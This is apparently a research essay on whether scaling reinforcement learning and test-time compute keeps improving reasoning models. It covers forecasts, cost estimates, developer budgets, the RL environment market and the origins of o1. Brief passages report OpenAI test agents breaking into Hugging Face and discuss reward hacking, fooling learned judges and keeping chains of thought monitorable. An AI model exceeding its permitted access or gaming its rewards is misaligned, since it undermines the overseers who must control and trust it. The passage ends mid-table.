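Jacob thought the effect in the o1 plots was real but would shrink. While RL compute was cheap, developers had little reason to save it by collecting more problems, but they would have more reason as their compute bills grew. He guessed that RL would need 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude of compute as pretraining for the same improvement, whereas Ord's numbers imply three times as many. On Jacob's guess, matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute.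 A large developer could reach the lower end of that range in several years of growth.

Another commenter objected to the whole idea of exchanging RL compute for tokens. Grok 4 probably had 10,000 times the RL compute of some earlier version of itself, and the commenter doubted that xAI could have matched it by giving that version a hundred times more tokens, because more test-time compute helps each model only up to a plateau, and RL raises the plateau. This seems right as a limit on the exchange rate, which can apply only to problems that both models can solve.

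Ord replied that he had made a similar point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make good use of chains of thought about thirty times longer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet could, and most of its gain came with those longer chains. RL unlocks the ability, but someone has to pay for the tokens each time a customer uses it. The commenter answered that this was much less contrarian than the essay's closing claim that the industry may have lost its way of turning more compute into more intelligence. Ord agreed that the line was stronger than he had intended. In the November 2025 version, he wrote that the industry "may be losing" this ability, and he allowed for a further hundredfold increase in RL compute after GPT-5, up from tenfold in the October version.

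Ord and the commenter still disagreed about how much customers would pay. Most subscribers pay under a dollar a day, and Ord thought ordinary people would pay at most about ten in the near future. Training costs can be spread over more users, but the cost of longer answers grows with every user and every question. He therefore expected tokens per question to grow only about as fast as tokens became cheaper, which he put at roughly threefold a year. The commenter expected customers to pay much more for models that could finish much longer tasks. That is more plausible for software companies than for people on a monthly subscription, as Ord partly conceded.

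### What reasoning training was worth

In 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match its reasoning counterparts. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of ordinary GPT models against their training compute, used it to find the compute corresponding to o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. The resulting ratio, called a compute-equivalent gain, was about nine on GPQA Diamond. Results on two sets of mathematics problems and for Anthropic's models ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

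The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary ones, so the first stretch of reinforcement learning improved them far more than the same compute spent on more pretraining would have. Ord doesn't dispute this, and his figures are about adding more reinforcement learning after that first stretch.

Ho and Berg attributed about half of Claude's gain to reasoning training and half to test-time compute, while Ord, looking at the same two models, attributed most of it to longer chains of thought. Ho and Berg measured the effect of training by running Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking switched off, but even then it wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. At the usual rate of about 30 points per tenfold increase in tokens, this extra length would be worth 9 to 14 points on an AIME-style test. Counting those points as test-time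 compute instead of training would bring the two estimates closer together.

Ho and Berg called their estimates highly uncertain. They had few models to work with, had to guess which base model each reasoning model was built on, and ignored other improvements in pretraining. The gain also varied by subject. On about a tenth of the benchmarks they examined, reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones.

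### Falling prices and thin data

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) is the fullest reply to Ord. It accepts that RL helps largely by letting models make use of longer outputs, but disputes how long the extra cost lasts. To score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the cost of reaching that score fell about threefold over eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

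Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the price of a fixed level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year as models get smaller, chains of thought get shorter and chips improve. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it costs $500 two years later. Epoch AI adds that cheaper models trained on the outputs of larger ones tend to do unusually well on benchmarks and can be more brittle on other tasks, so the real fall in price may be smaller.

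This counters the claim that high costs persist at any given level of ability, but it doesn't show that the next level will be cheap. A company that wants its newest model to solve harder problems each year still needs more tokens for those problems at release. Falling prices mean that fewer customers have to pay the release price, because the others can wait for it to drop.

Epoch AI points out that Ord estimated the RL slope from lines through a few points on axes without numbers. It also notes that the ScaleRL recipe rose more than twice as steeply as GRPO in a comparison at much smaller scale. Doubling the slope would cancel the difference between the two o1 plots. RL compute would then need to grow by only as many orders of magnitude as test-time compute for the same gain, and Ord's factor of a million would become a thousand. OpenAI may well have found such improvements after o3, since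 it had little reason to use RL compute sparingly while it was such a small part of the cost. But ScaleRL's curves also have ceilings, so a steeper slope over the measured range doesn't imply that the gains continue for longer.

### Forecasts and results to late 2026

Ord gave his clearest dates for a slowdown in an online discussion of his essays, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), on the day Epoch AI published its reply. He expected "a bit of slowdown" in 2026 and more noticeable slowing from 2027. He thought RL compute could still grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and about tenfold again after that, because OpenAI had already shown with GPT-4.5 that it could afford a much larger run. Overall, he expected compute scaling to contribute about half as much to AI progress as it had since 2020.

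| Forecast | Made | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RL compute reaches the overall limit within about a year, then slows (Epoch AI) | May 2025 | xAI reported parity with pretraining in July 2025, and Cursor reported in February 2026 that post-training had overtaken it; the largest developers gave no figures |
| High returns to reasoning for at least another year (Epoch AI) | 2025 | Steady gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index |
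| One or two more jumps after GPT-5, then no more cheap RL scaling (Ord) | November 2025 | Later models improved, but their RL compute is unknown |
| Slight slowing in 2026, more from 2027 (Tremlett and Ord) | February 2026 | No slowing visible in the index in 2026; the rest is still open |

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, while the highest score among models without reasoning training has risen by 6 points a year. The data run to September 2026 and do not show even the slight slowdown that Ord expected for that year.

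These estimates could easily miss a slowdown. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that better software cuts the compute needed for a given ability about sixfold each year. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it accounts for a little under half of the combined progress. Halving that contribution would lower the index's growth from 14 points a year to about 11. The margins of error on the scores of models such as o1 and o3 are about three points wide, so a slowdown of that size could take a year or more to show.

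Progress at the old rate would not refute Ord's slope either, because the index measures finished models and developers changed several things at once. Besides using more RL compute, they found better problems and algorithms, trained new base models and let models write more tokens per question. A developer could gain very little from each additional RL FLOP and still release a much better model. Ord expected that greater spending on test-time compute might keep METR's measurements rising, since cost counts for little in those tests.

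The timing is also ambiguous. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the index's acceleration of about 90% to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. METR's measure sped up by about 40% in October of that year. Epoch AI says the timing roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. That is fair given the uncertainty in such dates, but it is weak evidence that RL compute was the cause. The gap between 14 and 6 points is also hard to interpret, since developers had less reason to keep improving ordinary models once reasoning models did better.

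OpenAI's models may come closest to a controlled comparison. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, claims in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o as their base model. If so, pretraining can't explain the gains these models made over 18 months. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and Ho and Berg thought it quite possible that o3 was built on GPT-4.1 instead. Even with a single base model, the training problems, the algorithm and the length of the chain of thought could all have changed along with the compute.

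Benchmarks may also overstate progress outside the subjects they test. One of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* is METR's, which consists largely of software tasks, and another combines several mathematics tests. Software and mathematics both suit training with verifiable rewards. Ord argues that scores on such tests have become a poorer guide to a model's other abilities since reasoning models appeared.

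To isolate the effect of RL compute, a developer would have to train one base model with one recipe on one set of problems, varying the compute over several orders of magnitude, and test every version with the same number of tokens. The large developers may have run such experiments, but they have not published them. METR, which assessed Anthropic's progress in October 2026, saw more evidence than most outsiders do. According to a summary by Globaïa, it found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months and thought there was a significant risk of faster acceleration. This directly challenges the forecast of slowing in 2027. But it is a subjective judgment about one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, the evidence could help other developers move faster.

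## How the curves entered budgets and investment plans

Company budgets are another way to judge how much the curves mattered, because somebody had to pay for the compute on the horizontal axes. A spending increase isn't enough to show that a curve influenced the decision, even if an executive cited the curve to investors, because the company may have had other reasons, such as rising sales or fear of a competitor. Connecting a budget to a curve requires a record of the company using the curve to make the decision. Such records are scarce, even though sales pitches and spending totals are easy to find.

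### Amodei's forecast for RL spending

On 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that spending $1 million on the RL stage was enough for huge gains. He added that companies were hurrying to raise that spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars, an increase of a hundredfold to a thousandfold or more.

Amodei argued that companies usually spend more on training when methods become more efficient. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. A method that is twice as efficient cuts the cost of reaching 40% to $5 million, but he said companies respond by training a better model.

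His numbers show what this argument depends on. If a company spends x million dollars and its methods are m times as efficient, the score is

S = 20 + 20 log₁₀(mx)

At a budget of x million dollars, an extra million adds about 8.7/x percentage points. This amount doesn't depend on the efficiency m, so a better method improves the model without changing how much the next million adds. If each percentage point is worth $10 million to the company, the best budget is $87 million both before and after the improvement. Efficiency raises the best budget only if later points are worth more than earlier ones. Amodei thinks they are, because he expects the curve to lead to AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things. His view depends on how valuable such AI would be, which scaling curves don't measure.

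He had reasons to argue this way. The essay defends US export controls on chips to China, and the case for them is stronger if access to chips continues to decide who leads. He also runs a company that needed to raise the money. But he was in a position to know at least Anthropic's plans.

One of his predictions is harder to defend. He called early 2025 a "crossover point" at which several companies could produce good reasoning models, and he expected this period to end quickly as spending rose. A year later, Jensen Huang, then head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in a speech that open models were about six months behind the best ones and that new ones kept appearing (Rev's transcript, *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, 2026). Companies with less money were behind but could still make reasoning models.

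### Nvidia's case to investors

Nvidia began using the new curves to sell its chips within weeks of R1's release. When Nvidia (2025) announced its results that February, Huang said demand for its newest chips was strong because reasoning "adds another scaling law". CIO Dive also quotes him as saying that post-training takes "orders of magnitude more compute than pretraining alone", and reports his claim that a single query to a reasoning model can take a hundred times more compute.

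OpenAI's test-time plot for o1 spans a hundredfold range of compute, so Huang's figure for queries is plausible for a hard question. His claim about post-training was wrong by a wide margin as a description of a single developer's compute budget, based on what outsiders have since learned. R1's reinforcement learning took a small fraction of its pretraining compute. SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro, released a month after Huang spoke, took under 5% of the pretraining compute. Huang's list of post-training methods also included fine-tuning and distillation, so he may have been adding up the work of every company that adapts a model after one developer has pretrained it.

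In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (November 2025), finance chief Colette Kress said that the "three scaling laws" of pretraining, post-training and inference remained intact. She described a cycle in which more compute produces better models, which bring more users and profits, which pay for more compute. Only pretraining had a published law that researchers had tested over a wide range of compute. Nvidia also used the word "law" for post-training and inference, where most of the curves had no public formula.

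Nvidia has a commercial interest in this account, and it was also investing in several of the developers that buy its chips, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. Kress named spending by such developers as a source of growth. On the same call, she said roughly half of Nvidia's long-term opportunity came from large internet companies moving their existing work, such as search and recommendations, to its chips and to generative AI. By Nvidia's own estimate, then, much of the demand didn't depend on the reasoning curves.

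During 2026 Nvidia's argument moved away from the curves. In February, when analysts asked whether the big cloud companies could keep up capital spending of nearly $700 billion a year, Huang replied that compute and revenue had become essentially the same thing, as Gerut (2026) reported in Fortune. At its March conference, Nvidia (2026) still credited models that reason with driving "exponential compute demand", and it expected at least $1 trillion in sales of two chip generations through 2027. But Huang repeated that "compute is revenue" in the results Nvidia published in August. An investor who accepts this is relying more on customers continuing to pay for tokens than on another tenfold increase in RL compute raising test scores.

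### Nvidia's shares after R1

Nvidia's shares fell about 17% on 27 January 2025, after R1 had shown that another company could match o1 with reinforcement learning. The fall was the clearest test of whether investors treated OpenAI's plots as a guide to chip demand. Anyone who did had reason to buy, since more developers could now improve their models by spending more on training and on each answer.

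The most common explanation is that investors saw a good model built for a few million dollars and concluded that AI companies would need fewer chips. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America called the $5.58 million figure misleading because it left out research, experiments and data. The figure was also for DeepSeek's base model, which DeepSeek had released about a month before the fall, so if cost alarmed investors, they were slow to react.

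Amodei called the fall "baffling". He reasoned that a cheaper method leads companies to train better models with the same number of chips or more. He was a little less sure that R1 was harmless for AI companies than for Nvidia, which suggests another explanation. Investors may have expected developers to still want chips but have less money to buy them, because they would earn less from their models now that a competitor was giving away a similar one.

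Nvidia's later sales count against the prediction of falling demand. Its revenue was $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended the day before the fall and $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Nvidia attributes $107.6 billion of the later figure to data centres. Cloud services, recommendation systems and ordinary chatbots all contributed to the growth, so it doesn't establish that Amodei's explanation was right. The fall in Nvidia's share price does show that four months after OpenAI published the o1 plots, investors as a group did not treat a successful copy of o1 as good news for the company selling the compute. But one day's share price can't separate beliefs about scaling from worries about competition, trade policy or shares that were already expensive.

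### Research budgets

Spending records are more reliable than sales pitches, but few companies publish them in useful detail. Epoch AI estimated how much three developers spent on compute for research and development, and how much of that went to the final training runs of models they released. MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) had disclosed their totals when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

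| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Compute for research and development | About $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share for final training runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Approximate cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

The remaining compute went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Some of those experiments produce scaling curves, so developers were paying to measure the curves as well as to act on them. The table also supports Bank of America's objection. If DeepSeek's final run made up a similar share of its research compute and the base model cost about $6 million, all of its research compute would have cost roughly $26 million to $62 million.

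To put a price on the final runs at MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI started from the estimated FLOPs of each model and calculated

cost = FLOPs / (peak chip speed × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

with speed in FLOPs per second. On an H800 chip at 25% of peak speed and $2 an hour, 10²⁴ FLOPs of pretraining costs about $2.2 million. At 10% of peak, a plausible rate for reinforcement learning, the same number of FLOPs costs $5.6 million. Epoch AI's appendix gives a lower range for reinforcement learning than its main text, 1 to 10% instead of 5 to 20%. At 5%, the cost would be about $11 million.

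The shares for the two Chinese companies are also uncertain. Much of MiniMax's training cost comes from Hailuo, its family of video models, and without Hailuo's training runs the share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's total covers only what it paid outside suppliers for compute, so its real research budget may be larger and the share smaller.

None of these figures separates reinforcement learning from pretraining, but they do set a rough limit for OpenAI. If its final runs in this period cost about $500 million in total, the reinforcement learning for its released models must have cost less than that, and the total also includes GPT-4.5, which isn't a reasoning model. Judging by OpenAI's final runs, the "hundreds of millions" Amodei described was therefore still mostly a plan, though experiments with reinforcement learning would have added to the cost.

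Total compute budgets grew much faster than these runs can explain. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). These sums include the cost of answering customers' questions. OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. The o1 plots appeared in September 2024, too late for outside investors to have used them in financing most of that year's growth, and capacity grew at about the same rate afterwards. OpenAI's own researchers had seen the results earlier, so the results may have influenced decisions inside the company, but the record shows no jump that could be credited to the reasoning curves.

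Capital spending across the industry is even weaker evidence. Epoch AI puts it at close to $1 trillion a year, and estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google devotes about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements. A company can also rent out a data centre it built for its own models. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, part of the complex xAI built for training Grok, and some of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

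### The market for RL environments

Purchases of training tasks are easier to connect to reinforcement learning (RL), because developers buy them mainly for that purpose. An RL environment is a simulated setting in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, gives the example of a copy of PowerPoint. A supplier builds the copy and hires consultants or designers to write criteria for scoring slides. The model then makes presentations repeatedly, and training rewards the better ones.

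Coding environments are built from real fixes to programs. The model gets a program as it was before the fix, and tests check whether the model's own fix works. SemiAnalysis reports that SWE-rebench, a public collection of such tasks, started from 450,000 proposed code changes, of which 21,336, or about 5%, had suitable tests and could be run automatically. Demand for this material is so high that SemiAnalysis believes companies are buying failed start-ups just for their private code.

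By January 2026 more than 35 companies were selling environments, most of them start-ups with fewer than 20 employees. A copy of a website often cost about $20,000, and OpenAI had bought hundreds. Three hundred would cost $6 million, or about 0.1% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, and OpenAI could reuse them for later models. Expert labour costs much more. SemiAnalysis believes that Surge AI, which supplies both environments and the specialists who write and mark tasks, had revenue of close to $1 billion a year. That figure includes other data work, so it isn't an estimate of the market for environments, and nobody has published a reliable total.

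Anthropic bought environments from more than a dozen companies and was often a new company's first customer, which encouraged competition and may have lowered prices. OpenAI bought from fewer suppliers but spent more on data overall, and was building its own team to avoid paying suppliers' margins. Google had less need to buy copies of office software because it owns widely used products such as Docs and Sheets. These are SemiAnalysis's estimates, drawn partly from industry contacts, and the developers have not confirmed them.

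Chetan Rane, head of product for agents and RL environments at Scale AI, an older data supplier, said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months before. Kantrowitz (2026) reported this in February in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*. The title is broader than the evidence, since Rane was describing one supplier's work, not compute or the whole industry. Several developers had also stopped using Scale after Meta absorbed most of it, so its remaining customers may not be typical.

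Rane also said that reinforcement learning has "fundamental limitations" in carrying skills over to new situations. If so, a developer who wants a model to handle both accounts and concert bookings has to buy environments for both. The ceilings in the ScaleRL runs suggest another reason to keep buying environments, because new problems may raise a ceiling that more compute cannot. But no buyer has publicly said that it uses a fitted curve to decide when to buy more.

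American suppliers also sold to Chinese developers. ChinaTalk reported in November 2026 that these sales of training data came to roughly half a billion dollars, of which RL environments were only a part. It identified at least nine American companies with Chinese customers. AfterQuery reportedly earned half of its $100 million in annual revenue in China, while Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, earned 2% of its revenue there in the second quarter of 2026.

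These purchases save money on experiments for developers trying to catch up. Many of the environments on sale are poor, with faulty software or marking schemes that reward the wrong behaviour, and a developer may discover this only after an expensive training run. Chinese developers have reportedly bought the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because they expected them to work. American developers may pay four or five times more for exclusive rights, according to ChinaTalk, but a supplier's staff can still use what they have learned to build something similar for the next customer. The premium suggests that developers regard their choice of tasks as one of their most valuable secrets, which would fit how little they have published about it.

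### Demand for reasoning models

Spending on test-time compute depends on customer demand. In December 2026, OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reported that weekly requests to the company's large reasoning models per active business user rose 3.5-fold between 20 April and 22 November, while requests to all its models rose 1.4-fold. The share of requests going to large reasoning models therefore grew about 2.5-fold in seven months.

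OpenAI released three families of models in that period, and the researchers tested whether people moved to them for the kinds of work where the models had improved most. They sorted the tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of professional work, by business department. They then compared the gain from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 on each department's tasks with the growth in that department's use of frontier models. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, so benchmark gains account for about 12% of the variation in growth. With so few departments, a correlation at least that far from zero would appear about 15% of the time even if there were no relationship.

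The growth in use is much stronger evidence than the correlation, and it supports the view that businesses will use more test-time compute when they can get it. It doesn't show how much they will pay, which is what Ord and his critics disagreed about. OpenAI counted requests, and its summary doesn't discuss changes in prices, usage limits or default models, any of which could have moved people to larger models. The company was also studying its own customers while it was raising money to serve them.

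### Tracing decisions to curves

By August 2026, reinforcement learning had become important enough that OpenAI made announcements about individual stages of it. In July, agents that the company was testing had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. According to Axios, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had kept its largest planned frontier RL run on hold until 28 August. Giving the public a restart date suggests that the run was a major stage of training, but OpenAI did not say what it cost or how it had chosen its size, so the episode doesn't show that a curve guided the budget.

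Other decisions have left a clearer trail:

| Decision | Recorded link to measured results | Missing from the record |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's RL compute for Grok 4 | xAI said trends it saw while training Grok 3 Reasoning suggested it could go much further | The trends and the cost |
| Cursor's twentyfold increase for Composer 1.5 | Cursor published a rising curve and concluded that it could keep scaling | Whether it had a forecast before it spent the money |
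| DeepSeek's R1-Zero run | DeepSeek cited promising results from a smaller model | Any fitted forecast |
| OpenAI's tenfold increase from o1 to o3 | One chart covers both models | The reason for the increase and its cost |
| Purchases of RL environments | Suppliers and analysts describe their use in RL | How any buyer set its budget |
| New data centres | Nvidia cites scaling laws as a source of demand | How much capacity is for RL |

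xAI's is the only public account in which a developer says that a trend measured on one reasoning model led it to spend much more on the next. Even there, readers have to take the company's word for it. For OpenAI the same link is a reasonable inference, since it had the curve and then increased the compute, but its managers may have decided on the increase before they saw the later points. The lower rows of the table are more indirect still. A purchase of environments shows that a company wanted more reinforcement learning, and a data centre shows only that its owner expected to find some use for the chips.

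Developers who had seen the same plots also made very different choices. xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining on Grok 4 in July 2025. Google had used less than a twentieth as much for all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's post-training a few months earlier, and Alibaba's Qwen team was still at around 5% in January 2026, on SemiAnalysis's estimates. Differences in the companies' budgets, chips and supply of good tasks may explain much of the gap. OpenAI's plots also did not give developers a figure to aim for, unlike the Chinchilla formula.

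## Whether understanding came before building

In pretraining, measurement came before building. Kaplan and colleagues published their equations in January 2020, and OpenAI cited them four months later when it explained GPT-3's size. For reasoning models, the answer depends on whether we mean outside researchers or OpenAI. Outside researchers had no tested formula for RL compute until October 2025, thirteen months after OpenAI released o1, but people at OpenAI had been plotting the effects of step-by-step reasoning since 2021.

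### The order of events

| Date | Published research | Model building |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Jones's exchange rate in Hex; OpenAI's verifiers for word problems | OpenAI tests step-by-step prompts on GPT-3 |
| November 2022 | DeepMind's comparison of two ways to train verifiers | |
| May 2023 | OpenAI's study of labelling every step | |
| November 2023 | | Press reports of Q*, an OpenAI project on difficult mathematics |
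| July and August 2024 | Studies of repeated sampling and search | |
| September 2024 | Two o1 plots without units | OpenAI releases o1-preview |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek's recipe | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| July 2025 | | xAI reports equal RL and pretraining compute for Grok 4 |
| October 2025 | ScaleRL's formula | |

The sampling studies of summer 2024 came too late to have prompted o1. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, Q* became known as Strawberry during 2024 and was then released as o1, so the project was at least ten months old by then. Few outsiders knew how far the project had progressed. In mid-July 2024, Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* still placed human reasoning "somewhere on the horizon."

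Publication dates had also become a poor guide to what developers knew. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* noted in April 2023 that developers generally no longer disclosed how they trained their newest models. The absence of a published paper from that period is therefore weak evidence that nobody had run the experiment.

### Rewarding correct steps

OpenAI's main published work on reasoning before o1 was about judging solutions. In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier, a model that reads a solution to a word problem and predicts whether the final answer is right. A user can then generate many solutions and keep the one the verifier rates most likely to be right. Training the verifier this way is outcome supervision, because the labels depend only on the final answer. A solution with two mistakes that cancel out is still labeled correct.

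Process supervision labels each step of a solution rather than only the final answer. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared it with outcome supervision on grade-school mathematics and got about the same final-answer accuracy from both. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels.

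The researchers used a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human preferences to write solutions to problems from the MATH dataset, with each step on its own line. Human labellers marked the steps as positive, negative or neutral. To qualify for most of the work, a labeller had to match the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time on 30 trial questions. The training set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

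The team mostly showed labellers solutions that its current reward model rated highly but whose final answers were wrong, because each of these contained a mistake that the model had missed. Smaller experiments suggested that choosing solutions this way, rather than at random, made the labels about 2.6 times as useful.

From the labels, the team trained a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. The score for a whole solution is the product of these probabilities:

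S = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A ten-step solution that scores 0.98 on every step gets 0.82 overall. If one of those steps drops to 0.2, the overall score falls to 0.17. The formula also favours short solutions, since forty steps at 0.98 score only 0.45.

In the main test, the language model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and the process reward model picked one per problem. Its pick was correct for 78.2% of the problems. A reward model trained only on final answers did slightly better than a majority vote, and the process reward model's lead over both grew with the number of solutions. The 500 problems later became a standard test called MATH-500, on which DeepSeek reported R1's scores.

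The comparison was unfair because the two reward models had different training data. The outcome model was trained on roughly ten times as much data, chosen at random, while the process model was trained mostly on convincing wrong solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with models pretrained with about 200 times less compute, and used the large process model instead of people to label the solutions. When the solutions were the same and only the labels differed, process supervision gave better results at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues think DeepMind found the two methods tied because a small amount of process supervision does about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision.

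The advantage also held on 234 questions from science and mathematics exams too recent to be in GPT-4's pretraining data. The process model chose a correct answer for 72.9% of them, the outcome model for 63.8%, and a majority vote for 61.3%.

The researchers deliberately left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged, so none of this was reinforcement learning. They measured only how well the reward models could choose among that model's answers. Later work would have to test whether training against such a reward would improve a model or teach it to exploit the reward.

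### The safety claim and what followed

Lightman and colleagues also presented process supervision as a safer way to train AI. Outcome supervision rewards whatever produces the right result, and in the worst case a model learns to get the reward in ways its developers did not intend. Process supervision rewards a chain of thought that people have approved, so the reasoning is more likely to be understandable as well as correct. Safety methods often reduce performance, which discourages companies under commercial pressure from using them. This reduction is known as an alignment tax. Process supervision improved performance, so the researchers said it had a negative alignment tax and hoped this would encourage developers to adopt it.

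Good evidence supports the part of that claim about accuracy, at least in mathematics, but the part about safety rests only on argument. The experiments counted correct answers and did not test whether process supervision made any model behave better.

Other methods have replaced human labelling as the usual way to supervise steps, and *LeanPRM* (2026) traces them. Math-Shepherd estimates the quality of a step by finishing the solution many times from that point and counting the correct answers, much as Snell and colleagues did. OmegaPRM does this on a larger scale with a tree search, and RL Tango trains the checker from final results. *LeanPRM* takes step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a model that judges proofs written in ordinary language.

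Verifiable rewards became more common than process reward models in the training of reasoning models. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a process reward model is still a learned judge, so the model being trained can learn to fool it, and people can't easily see why it approves a step. Checking the final answer with a program avoids both problems. DeepSeek tried process reward models for R1 and gave them up.

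### From process supervision to o1

Many of the same people worked on the 2023 paper and o1. Four of the paper's ten authors (Hunter Lightman, Vineet Kosaraju, Karl Cobbe and Ilya Sutskever) are among the 21 foundational contributors that OpenAI lists for o1, and a fifth, Bowen Baker, is listed as a contributor. The paper's acknowledgements include another four of the 21. Jerry Tworek, who led o1 overall, co-wrote the 2021 verifier paper. Uesato later moved to OpenAI and worked on o1's safety evaluations.

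The overlap in staff does not mean that OpenAI trained o1 with process supervision. Outside researchers who tried to reconstruct o1 in late 2024 had rewards for intermediate steps among their leading guesses, but R1 soon showed that a model could reach similar scores without them. OpenAI did use a learned scoring function to rank o1's answers to AIME problems, but that function may or may not have been based on the 2023 reward model.

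In an interview soon after the release, Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Lightman said he had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics. The team had built various specialised systems for this, and the model that convinced him used the new method and scored higher than all of them. He did not say whether the process-supervised system was among those it beat, but it probably was.

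The safety reasoning changed too. In 2023 the argument was for rewarding good reasoning directly. In the o1 announcement, OpenAI argued that it should not train the chain of thought on company policy or user preferences, so that people could monitor it. The two positions don't strictly conflict, because marking a step of algebra as correct is different from training a model to sound well behaved. But the more a developer rewards reasoning for looking right to a supervisor, the less the developer can learn from reading it.

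*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, an essay written after OpenAI reported o3's first results, shows how easy it was to confuse process supervision with outcome supervision. It originally described reinforcement learning on the chain of thought as a form of process supervision, and therefore fairly good news for safety. In a later edit, the author withdrew this and said that more such training would be bad news. If a program scores only the final answer, the training is outcome supervision, no matter how long the chain of thought is.

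### The o1 team's account

At an online event on 3 October 2024, OpenAI researcher Giambattista Parascandolo showed his slides from 2021, when he had just joined the company. In one problem, a shop sold 29 bags of potatoes and then 17 more, each weighing 7 kilograms, and GPT-3 had to give the total weight sold in kilograms. It answered 46, the number of bags. When he asked it to think first, it calculated 203 kilograms for the first batch and 119 for the second, then added them to get 322.

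He also showed an early plot of GPT-3's performance on mathematics problems against the number of attempts. Instructions such as "think step by step" raised the curve a lot. OpenAI therefore had a curve for repeated sampling about three years before Brown and colleagues published theirs, although from a much smaller experiment. Prompted reasoning was short and unreliable, and Parascandolo saw no easy way to train a model to do better by imitation, because people rarely write down their inner monologue. The hope was that a model could develop its own way of reasoning through reinforcement learning.

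In the Sequoia Capital interview, Noam Brown, who had previously built poker-playing AI, said the company's leaders were convinced that something in this direction had to work and kept funding it through years of setbacks. Lightman was less sure. Both describe the same turning point, when a model began to detect its own mistakes and backtrack. The team had discussed at length how to produce that behaviour. Eventually they simply let the model think for longer, as a baseline, and it started to backtrack even though nobody had designed it to.

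Lightman said OpenAI pursues a direction when "the trends start to line up". Ahmed El-Kishky said at the October event that the team had "stumbled upon a new paradigm" with test-time compute, and that nobody fully understood its limits yet. One speaker estimated that hundreds of experiments had failed. These descriptions are compatible if the researchers found the effect by trial and error, measured it, and then committed to scaling it up. The researchers credited trends in their own results and didn't claim to have predicted o1's performance with a formula.

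The researchers were talking about a success they had just launched, so they may have remembered their work as more deliberate than it was. That makes their admissions of doubt and surprise more convincing.

### Testing the repeat

The pretraining history had four parts, and each has some counterpart in the history of reasoning models:

| Part | Pretraining | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring a regularity in small experiments | Kaplan and colleagues, with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters | Hex from 2021; sampling and search on language models; OpenAI's internal tests |
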